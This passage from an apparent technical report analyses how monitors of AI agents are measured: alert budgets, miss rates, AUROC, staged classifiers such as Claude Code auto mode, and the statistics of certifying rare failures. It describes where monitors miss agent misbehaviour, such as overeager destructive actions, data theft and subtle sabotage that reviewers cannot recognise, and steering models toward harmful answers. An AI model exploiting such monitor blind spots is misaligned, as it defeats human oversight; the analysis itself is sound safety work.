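An operator who keeps *f* at 0.1% and reviews 1,000 of the alerts at random will find about one bad episode a day. The monitor's own miss rate is still 5%, but reviewers never see 99% of the bad episodes. Raising the threshold until only 1,000 alerts remain would be much better, even if the monitor then missed half of all bad episodes, because reviewers would see the other 50. Developers should therefore report the miss rate at the *f* their reviewers can sustain, here 10^−5, since that is where the monitor will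 actually run.

Such a low rate of alerts is possible in practice. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that in five months OpenAI's monitor analysed tens of millions of internal coding runs and sent about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts to human review. That is one to ten alerts per 100,000 runs, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. The number of alerts doesn't measure how many bad runs the monitor missed at that setting.

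The highest acceptable false alarm rate falls as the fleet grows. With five times as many episodes and the same reviewers, 475 of the 1,000 alerts would be real, and *f* would have to fall from about nine in a million to about one in a million. A higher threshold would lower *f* enough but also raise *m*, so the number of undetected failures would grow faster than the fleet.

Having enough reviewers to check every alert may not solve the problem either. Axelsson believed that security staff who mostly see false alarms learn to ignore all alarms, even when they have time to investigate each one. He cites old security lore that the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms. For half of the alerts in the running example to be real, *f* would have to be just under one in a million.

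### Why AUROC reveals little at this scale

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad episode scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate *f*, so its area is the average recall over all values of *f* from 0 to 100%. Only one part in 100,000 of that range lies below *f* = 10^−5, so recall there has almost no effect on the AUROC.

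When alerts are limited, a monitor with a higher AUROC can catch fewer bad episodes. For example, one hypothetical monitor catches no bad episodes while its false-positive rate *f* is below 10^−5 and all of them once *f* is above that, which gives an AUROC of 0.99999. Another scores half of the bad episodes higher than any harmless one and ranks the rest at random, for an AUROC of 0.75. With a budget just under 1,000 alerts a day, the first monitor catches no bad episodes and the second catches at least 50 a day.

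Real monitors show milder versions of this. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of the positive cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Another, with an AUROC of 0.922, caught none of 38 cases in which an agent had carried out an attacker's instructions. Part of the gap between AUROC and the share of cases caught arises because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts but limited false alarms over cases of ten attempts each.

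Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor, on two different language models. The AUROCs were nearly identical, 0.930 and 0.934, and the miss rates were similar, 10.0% and 11.7%. But the monitor flagged 17.3% of harmless runs with one model and 3.8% with the other. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.10 with the former and 0.32 with the latter.

### Review in stages

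Layered review saves computing, and it also eases the trade-off between misses and false alarms. If each stage, from the cheap filter to the human reviewer, flags a share *f_i* of the harmless episodes that reach it and wrongly clears a share *m_i* of the bad ones, then for *r* stages

pipeline *f* = *f_1* × *f_2* × ... × *f_r*

pipeline *m* = 1 − (1 − *m_1*)(1 − *m_2*)...(1 − *m_r*)

The stages' false alarm rates multiply, so the pipeline's overall false alarm rate shrinks quickly. But the pipeline also misses every bad episode that the first stage flags and a later stage clears, so its miss rate is higher than the first stage's unless later stages clear no bad episodes.

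Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both. Auto mode replaces the user's approval of each action by the company's coding agent with a two-stage classifier. A fast filter, told to block when in doubt, answers yes or no, and the classifier then reconsiders anything blocked with written reasoning. Anthropic counted errors per action:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
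|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the dangerous overeager actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user's request to "clean up the PR" did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

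If these rates held for episodes in the running example, 83 of the 100 bad episodes would remain flagged, along with 400,000 false alarms a day. To reach 1,000 alerts a day, the operator would need another stage that removes more than 99.7% of the false alarms. If that stage also cleared 11% of the remaining bad episodes, and human reviewers then dismissed a tenth of the rest, the whole pipeline would miss about 34% of bad episodes, compared with 7% for the first filter. This can still be a good design, because the first filter alone might miss far more if its threshold were strict enough to produce only 1,000 alerts.

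The human stage may be weaker than the figure of a tenth suggests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions, each with one approval prompt that contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had to review every action in a test environment, which is a different job from investigating alerts, and Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default. Still, someone who reads 1,000 alerts that are nearly all false is in a similar position to the testers.

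If software handles the flag, the operator can accept a higher *f*. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route, so a false alarm typically leads to just one retry. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. False alarms accumulate over an episode, as Gao points out, just as misses accumulate over a fleet. At 0.4% per action, if errors are independent, an episode with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. This is tolerable when the agent can try something else, but would be unworkable if an analyst had to review every block.

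### Why *f* is easier to measure than *m*

When only one episode in a million is bad, the share of all traffic that the monitor flags is almost exactly the false-alarm rate *f*, so the operator can measure *f* without labelling any episodes. According to a formula in Gao's paper, the operator needs at least about 300,000 independent harmless episodes to set a threshold that keeps *f* below 10^−5 with 95% confidence. The example fleet completes that many in less than five minutes.

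Bad episodes are scarce, so *m* is much harder to estimate than the false alarm rate. Anthropic measured its 0.4% false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions, which puts the true rate between about 0.3% and 0.5%. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic explains that the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and then someone has to capture and label it.

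Research test sets are often too small to measure even *f* at the level a fleet needs. Naagarajan and Streif's precision estimates rest on 21 successful runs, so each false alarm moves *f* by almost five percentage points. Advani's collection has 8,146 successful runs, but a single false alarm among them would still put *f* at about 12 × 10^−5. Researchers may also choose the threshold on the same harmless examples they use to measure the result. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions hidden in what agents read, did this and acknowledged that it favours the detectors, because operators have to choose the threshold in advance in a real deployment.

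A threshold chosen in advance can turn out wrong. Two of Gao's monitors had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. In a live fleet, about twice as many alerts as planned would arrive, so an operator would notice the error within hours and could raise the threshold. But if the miss rate in the running example doubled from 5% to 10%, the reviewers would receive 995 alerts a day instead of 1,000, and nobody would notice unless someone audited unflagged episodes.

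## How many tests it takes to certify a low rate

A developer can measure a monitor's miss rate with positive test cases, which are episodes already known to be bad, either real or constructed. Even if the monitor flags every one, its miss rate may be above zero, and the number of cases determines how high it could still be. To show that a monitor meets the strictest target in the running example, a developer would need millions of cases.

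### The rule of three

If the true miss rate is *m*, the monitor flags all of *n* independent positive cases with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a clean result is. At some value of *m*, its probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is very nearly −*m*, so

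*m* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent trials show no event, the event rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Three hundred positive cases without a miss therefore show only that *m* is below 1%. Here is what the rule requires for the targets in the running example:

| Accepted chance of any miss | Period | Highest permitted miss rate *m* | Positive cases needed, with no miss |
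|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One day | 0.69% | 430 |
| 1% | One day | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 50% | One year | 0.0019% | 158,000 |
| 1% | One year | 0.0000275% | 11 million |

The example fleet would take about three centuries to produce the 11 million bad episodes that the last row requires. An operator who can tolerate up to ten misses a day needs only about 130 clean cases to show the required 2.3% miss rate.

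If the monitor misses something, the upper bound rises. With one miss, the bound is the rate at which one miss or none would have a 5% chance. If λ is *n* × *m*, the Poisson formula gives e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 4.7 and the bound is about 4.7/*n*. With two misses, it is about 6.3/*n*. A developer who expects one miss therefore needs 17 million cases instead of 11 million to reach the strictest target.

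The developer has to choose *n* before looking at the results. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, warn that stopping as soon as an interval looks satisfactory raises the true error rate. Suppose a developer plans to stop at 11 million cases if there is no miss and continue to 17 million if there is one. A monitor whose miss rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

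The Clopper-Pearson bound is the exact version of these bounds for any number of misses. It is the miss rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer misses in *n* trials is exactly 5%. The 32% bound given earlier for 10 misses in 50 trials is an example. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound to test control software that a vendor supplies without revealing how it works. For 95% confidence, the paper expresses the bound as the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. The bound is valid only if the trials are independent and all have the same chance of failure, so GS and colleagues restart their simulator from a fresh random state before every episode.

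When a test finds no misses, the exact bound is almost the same as the rule of three (0.99% instead of 1% for 300 cases). A small test set gives a loose bound with either formula. If Anthropic's auto mode classifier had caught all 52 of the real overeager actions in its test, the upper bound on its miss rate would still have been 5.6%.

### How often a bad system passes

The same formula gives the chance of false certification, in which a test shows no failures even though the true failure rate is above the permitted one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this chance for public sets of prompts that developers use to test AI models for harmful answers. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 prompts in one such set, AdvBench. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the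 eight sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

| True failure rate | Clean result with 520 tests | With 2,100 | With 10,000 | With 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These are the chances that a system with a given failure rate passes. The chance that a system which has passed is in fact bad also depends on how likely it was to be bad beforehand. Kaur therefore asks how far a result should move somebody's opinion. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either some value *p* or half of it, and an assessor begins by thinking the two equally likely. Kaur's figures for 520 prompts imply the following:

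| Higher rate *p* | Belief in *p* after a clean test | Belief in *p* after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |
| 0.001% | 49.9% | 67% |

A clean test is strong evidence against the higher rate when that rate is 1%, because a model with that rate would normally give about five harmful answers. When the higher rate is 0.001%, a clean test is likely at either rate, so the assessor learns almost nothing from it.

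Kaur finds that a clean test of 520 prompts carries more evidence than a single harmful answer when *p* is above about 0.13%, and less when it is below. This is correct about the amount of evidence, but it can mislead at the top of the table. At 1%, one harmful answer also lowers the assessor's belief in the higher rate, because that rate would produce about five. The two results shift the assessor's belief in opposite directions only when *p* is below about 0.27%.

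A bigger test moves these limits but does not remove them. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the feasible maximum. Even if all of them are clean, they cannot halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1.4 × 10^−5. The strictest miss rate in the running example is 50 times lower than this threshold.

The better a test distinguishes good systems from bad ones, the fewer trials it needs. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign (an organised attempt to make a model misbehave) succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are invented, and a developer would have to measure the 90% on a model known to be unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial, however many attempts it contains, because each attempt builds on the ones before.

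For a monitor, the equivalent is a team that tries to construct bad episodes the monitor will miss. If a skilled team fails, misses are probably hard to produce deliberately. That result is useful when the threat is a model that tries to evade the monitor, but it does not establish how often misses happen by accident in a hundred million ordinary episodes.

Strict tests also reject good monitors. A monitor whose true miss rate is half the permitted one has only a 22% chance of passing a rule-of-three test, which allows no misses. To pass 95% of the time, its miss rate would have to be about 1/58 of the permitted one. A developer can make the test fairer by allowing some misses, but the test must then be longer. To pass 95% of monitors that miss at half the permitted rate and fail 95% of those that miss at exactly the permitted rate, it needs about ten times as many cases and has to allow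 up to 22 misses. For the strictest target, that means more than 110 million positive cases.

### Test cases that resemble one another

These numbers apply to independent test cases, but developers often produce cases in groups of variants. Suppose a developer writes 120 scenarios in which an agent misbehaves and has a language model write 25 variants of each, which makes 3,000 positive cases. If the monitor flags all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate. However, a monitor that catches one variant will probably catch the other 24, so the variants provide less information than 25 separate scenarios would.

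Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation

A cluster is a family of related cases. The correlation is 0 if results within a cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if results within a cluster are always identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 variants per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 3,000 cases are equivalent to about 880 independent ones and the bound rises to 0.34%. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 120, and the bound is 2.5%.

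The design effect describes how clustering changes the variance of an estimated rate, so it is only a rough guide for a test with no misses. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. She recommends reporting the exact bound for all 3,000 cases and a second bound from a model that represents the clustering directly. One such model is the beta-binomial, in which each scenario has its own miss rate. With the same correlation of 0.1, it gives a bound of about 0.2%, which is twice the naive bound but lower than the bound from the design effect.

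If the monitor misses nothing, the developer cannot use the test to estimate how correlated the misses are. The developer then has to take the correlation from another test or assume the worst and count scenarios instead of cases. In the worst case, the strictest target would require 11 million separate scenarios, which is more than any company will write.

The same problem arises when a developer runs each test case several times. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

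### Bounding *b* and *m* separately

An operator ultimately cares about the undetected failure rate *p*. Because *p* equals *b* × *m*, bounding *b* and *m* separately may take fewer tests than bounding *p* directly. Suppose *p* has to be below 10^−9. To show this directly, a developer would need about 3 billion episodes with no undetected failures. Alternatively, the developer could show that *b* is below 10^−5 and *m* is below 10^−4, which together imply the same bound on *p*.

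If each of the two bounds holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold with at least 95% confidence. At 97.5%, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 3.7. The developer therefore needs about 370,000 ordinary episodes with no bad ones, and about 37,000 positive cases with none missed by the monitor. That is roughly 400,000 cases, about 7,000 times fewer than 3 billion.

The multiplication holds even if bad episodes and misses are not independent, because *m* counts misses only among bad episodes. The shortcut requires that people can recognise bad episodes without the monitor, and that the positive cases represent the bad episodes that occur in practice.

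Even when bad episodes are recognisable, checking 370,000 episodes at ten minutes each would take one person about 30 years of full-time work. The developer cannot use the monitor to do this checking, because any bad episode it missed would count as harmless and make *b* look lower than it is.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and how much this matters depends on which episodes they get wrong. If they overlook a random half of all bad episodes, the bounds on *b* and *p* both double, which a developer could tolerate. But suppose one episode in 10,000 contains a subtle kind of sabotage that neither the reviewers nor the monitor can recognise. The reviewers would find no bad episodes, and nobody would think to include this kind among the positive cases. The test would certify that *p* is below 10^−9 when it is really at least 10^−4, or 100,000 times higher.

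This is a small worry for some harms. In Advani's customer-service runs, for example, the database showed whether a refund had gone through, whatever the agent claimed. The worry is more serious when it takes judgement to decide whether something was harmful, or when the agent may be hiding the harm.

The need for representative positive cases conflicts with the attempt to show that *b* is low. If 370,000 ordinary episodes contain no bad ones, they give the developer no real examples to test the monitor on. The better the model behaves, the more the developer has to rely on constructed cases, which may be easier to catch than real misbehaviour.

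### The older argument about ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all airplanes of one type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains how to convert this requirement into a failure rate. A hundred airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million flight hours. If ten subsystems can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, each of these hundred failures has to be rarer than about 10^−9 per hour. The rate has to be this low because the requirement covers a whole fleet, as in the running example.

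Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, asked how long it would take to confirm such a rate by testing. They took a system with a 10^−9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which fails on average once in 10 billion hours, and calculated the expected wait for a single failure:

| Copies under test | Expected time to one failure |
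|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that such systems were usually too expensive to build more than ten copies. They concluded that nobody could establish such rates by experiment, and repeated this conclusion in a journal version in 1993.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who has no prior opinion about a program and has seen it run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. They would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on a billion more.

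Littlewood and Strigini also argued that other evidence could not make up the difference. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. A developer's good record helps only a little. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one kind, but the gain is far smaller than the several orders of magnitude needed.

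They proposed instead to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be so reliable. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Rushby gives the same figure, 10^−4, as roughly the lowest failure rate that random testing can feasibly measure. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low takes 30,000 tests without a failure. An annex to the international safety standard IEC 61508 lists 300,000 failure-free demands, at 95% confidence, for the standard's strictest level.

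The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for, so 10^−4 is not a law. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that people often cited them for a fixed limit of 10^−4 or 10^−5, which they had never proposed. They still thought their basic message was valid.

AI has reduced the time testing takes. If its episodes last ten minutes, the example fleet does about 1,900 years of work every day and completes 3 billion episodes in a month. Butler and Finelli's waiting times are no obstacle at that speed. But rare faults also show up sooner. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. In the example fleet, each such fault would cause an error every two or three days.

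But somebody still has to decide whether each of the 3 billion runs was a success. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubt had shifted to other things, such as the test oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. For some programs the oracle can be simple, because the right answer is a number that another program can calculate. The oracle for an AI monitor has to judge whether an agent misbehaved, which is the task the developer built the monitor to do.

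In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) reject this way of reasoning about software, arguing that runs of a program are not independent trials with a constant chance of failure. A program that mishandles leap days, started on 1 March 2016, would run perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that the program can run for two hours. Similarly, testing a monitor on a million short transcripts provides little evidence about how it will perform on transcripts that are millions of tokens long.

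Random sampling answers part of this objection. If a developer draws test episodes at random from real traffic, the chance of drawing one that the monitor gets wrong is the same on every draw, even if the monitor is perfectly predictable. But the resulting bound applies only to the traffic sampled, not to conditions that have not arisen yet.

Daniels and Tudor are more optimistic than Littlewood and Strigini were. They report that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed to the industry's DO-178B standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record is impressive, but it leaves out accidents in which the requirements were at fault, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the software worked as specified. The record also accumulated after the aircraft had entered service, which is when Littlewood and Strigini had said convincing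 evidence would become available. AI developers will find it harder to build a similar record, because they replace their models every few months and a reliability claim covers only the version tested.

### Redundancy, proof and prior belief

Engineers have long tried to use what they know about a system's structure to show failure rates too low for testing to confirm. One idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same execution about 3 times in a trillion.

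Butler and Finelli objected mainly that nobody can verify that the versions fail independently. They cite an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Testing can also miss a dangerous amount of correlation. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, joint failures would occur about 10^−10 times per hour. If the true rate is 10^−7, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing will most likely show no joint failures. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of several AI monitors likewise risks underestimating how often they all miss the same thing.

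Rushby describes a safer way to multiply probabilities when a complex system is paired with a much simpler monitor. The assessor estimates the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would ever fail, rather than its failure rate. The complex system's failures and the monitor's imperfection are conditionally independent, so the assessor may multiply the two probabilities. If the system fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the combined probability of failure is at most one in a million.

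This works only if perfection is plausible. A short program that blocks all network connections might qualify after careful verification. A language model that reads transcripts does not qualify, because developers already know that it misses some cases. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the result unchanged.

Another approach is to prove that a program is correct for most inputs and test it on the rest. Ray and Thakkar describe a small safety program whose fault can occur only when its input is 50 or more, which happens in about 0.6% of cases. An automated solver proves that the program is correct on all smaller inputs, so testing can concentrate on that 0.6%. In general, if the unproven inputs make up a share *w* of actual use and the permitted failure rate is τ, the number of clean tests needed falls from 3/τ to 3*w*/τ. For τ = 10^−9, this gives:

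| Share of use not covered by proof | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| All of it | 3 billion |
| One in a thousand | 3 million |
| One in a million | 3,000 |

These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. In experiments, Ray and Thakkar's tool determined the exact rate at which a given property held for 59 of 126 benchmark programs and gave an interval for the rest. The method needs a precise definition of failure, a solver that can handle the program, and exact knowledge of how often each input occurs. We have none of these for a learned monitor. For example, nobody has a formal definition of sabotage that could be used to prove that a language model always recognises it.

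The method does apply to the agent's surroundings. Suppose a developer can prove that an agent has no access to customer data in 99.9% of episodes. The agent can then steal that data only in the remaining 0.1%, so the developer can sample from just those episodes. A direct test of *p* < 10^−9 for this harm would need 3 million episodes instead of 3 billion. Isolation limits how often the harm can happen, but the developer still has to measure the monitor's miss rate in the remaining episodes by testing.

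Bayesian methods let an assessor combine tests with other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. A strong prior can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but it may be little more than a guess. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to limit this danger. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the assessor commits only to a few beliefs, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below some value. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the system.

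This caution can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared it with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. An assessor who keeps only a few of the probabilities in that prior, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs between 39,000 and 47,000 demands without a failure.

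The savings come when the assessor has good reason to believe that the system may be perfect. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program never fails and has no opinion about how bad it is otherwise. Under Salako and Muhammad's formula for this case, about 143,000 tests without a failure bring the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand down to 2.75 × 10^−7. Reaching the same figure with the uniform prior would take 3.6 million. One observed failure would remove the advantage, since it proves that the program is not perfect. An assessor of a learned monitor can't start with the belief that the monitor may be perfect, for the same reason that Rushby's multiplication fails.

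Correlation between tests also makes a low rate harder to certify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyzes the case where successive runs of a program can influence one another. It shows that when the other evidence for reliability is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence eventually falls as failure-free runs accumulate, so further testing becomes futile.

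For a learned monitor, prior belief and proof do little to reduce the number of positive cases needed for testing. A developer who needs to show a miss rate far below 10^−4 must either find those cases or estimate the rate indirectly, by extrapolating from more common events or oversampling the rare ones.

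## Estimating rates too small to observe directly

If a model answers 1,000 test queries harmlessly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on its rate of harmful answers. The bound is the same whether the model came close to a harmful answer on fifty of those queries or on none. The two main ways to learn more from a small test are to measure how close the model came to failing and extrapolate, or to deliberately make failures common and correct the estimate accordingly. Both require assumptions that counting failures does not. Nearly all the published work is about how often models misbehave rather than how often monitors miss the misbehavior.

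### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability*, *p_i*, as the probability that a sampled answer to query *i* shows the behaviour in question. In a single trial, a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 almost always looks as safe as one with a probability of zero, but a developer can tell them apart by measuring the probability itself.

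A few queries usually carry most of the risk, and a larger deployment includes worse ones. A test of 1,000 queries contains, roughly, the worst query in a thousand, while a deployment of a million contains the worst in a million. To predict how the maximum grows, Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability *p_i* to a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p_i*)

with natural logarithms. The score rises with *p_i* and can take any value, so a line extended through the scores never implies a probability above 1. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest scores from many distributions follow a simple pattern:

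log(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *c*

where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that a share 1/*n* of queries would exceed is then the forecast for the worst of *n* queries. The theory also allows two other patterns. They motivate this one by analogy with the scaling laws that relate a model's errors to the computing power used to train it, so the case for it depends mainly on how well the forecasts turn out.

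In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p_i* for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^−6. The table extends the line for two possible values of the worst query in a thousand:

| Queries | Worst query (first case) | Worst query (second case) |
|---|---|---|
| 100, measured | 10^−6 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000, measured | 10^−4 | 10^−5 |
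| 10,000, forecast | 0.2% | 0.007% |
| 100,000, forecast | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000, forecast | 6.5% | 0.13% |

A tenfold difference in one measurement becomes a fiftyfold difference in the forecast for a million queries. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it less sensitive to any single measurement, but ten points is still a small sample.

An operator may care more about the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour than about the worst query. Jones and colleagues call this chance, 1 − ∏(1 − *p_i*), the *aggregate risk*. They forecast it by drawing *n* elicitation probabilities *p_i* at random, taking ordinary values from the test and extreme ones from the fitted line.

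Their main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 automatically generated queries for each. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. For comparison they used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Here are the average errors, converted from logarithms to factors:

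| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 300 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of a factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. In many of these errors, both the forecast and the true probability were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the line underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

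Most of these elicitation probabilities are for one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because a developer can compute the probability of a given sentence in one pass through the model. They exclude other sentences with the same content. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and checked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecast was above 50% in 75% of the cases where the worst query's probability was below 50% in the test but the worst query's probability in deployment was above 50%.

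The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 queries to 90,000. Forecasting one day of the running example from 1,000 test episodes would mean extending the line over five orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but nobody has shown that it does. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change what they ask.

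### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring a small elicitation probability by repetition is expensive. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, even a rough estimate takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell and colleagues reduce this cost with importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They draw answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and then weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. For *k* answers *x_1* to *x_k*, the estimated rate is

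(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x_i*) × *P*(*x_i*) / *Q*(*x_i*)

Here *P* and *Q* are the probabilities that the original model and the unsafe version produce that exact text, and *h* is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

They build the unsafe version by activation steering, which changes a network's internal activations while it runs and needs no retraining. For harmful requests, they partly remove a direction in the activations that corresponds to refusing. To keep the unsafe version similar to the original model, they also mix the two versions' word probabilities or let the original take over after the first few words.

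Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is harmful and that harmful answers come in two types. The numbers are invented:

| Answer | Original model | Unsafe version | Weight (*P*/*Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, type A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Harmful, type B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.6 | Not needed, since *h* = 0 |

Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 are type A and 100 are type B. Their weights add up to 100 × 0.0004 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 10^−4, the correct rate. A developer who drew 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answers.

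In the experiments, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate rates around 10^−4 from 500 answers. But direct sampling is a weak check at such rates. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 direct answers per query, which at a rate of 10^−4 contain one harmful answer on average, and they left out queries for which direct sampling found none. Some of their estimates are too low for any feasible amount of direct sampling to confirm, such as 5 × 10^−12 for one query to Microsoft's Phi-4 model.

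When they reworded that query without trying to trick the model, the estimated rate for the most harmful of 25 rewordings was 0.15%. Developers may therefore learn little from an accurate rate for one query about the rate when another user words it differently. Importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues approximated with fixed sentences, but a developer still has to extrapolate from the tested queries to the whole deployment. Angell and colleagues tried extrapolating from about 2,300 rewordings to the worst of about 5,400 others, and their predictions were good. The test was easy, since the second set was only about twice as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both.

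### When the weights mislead

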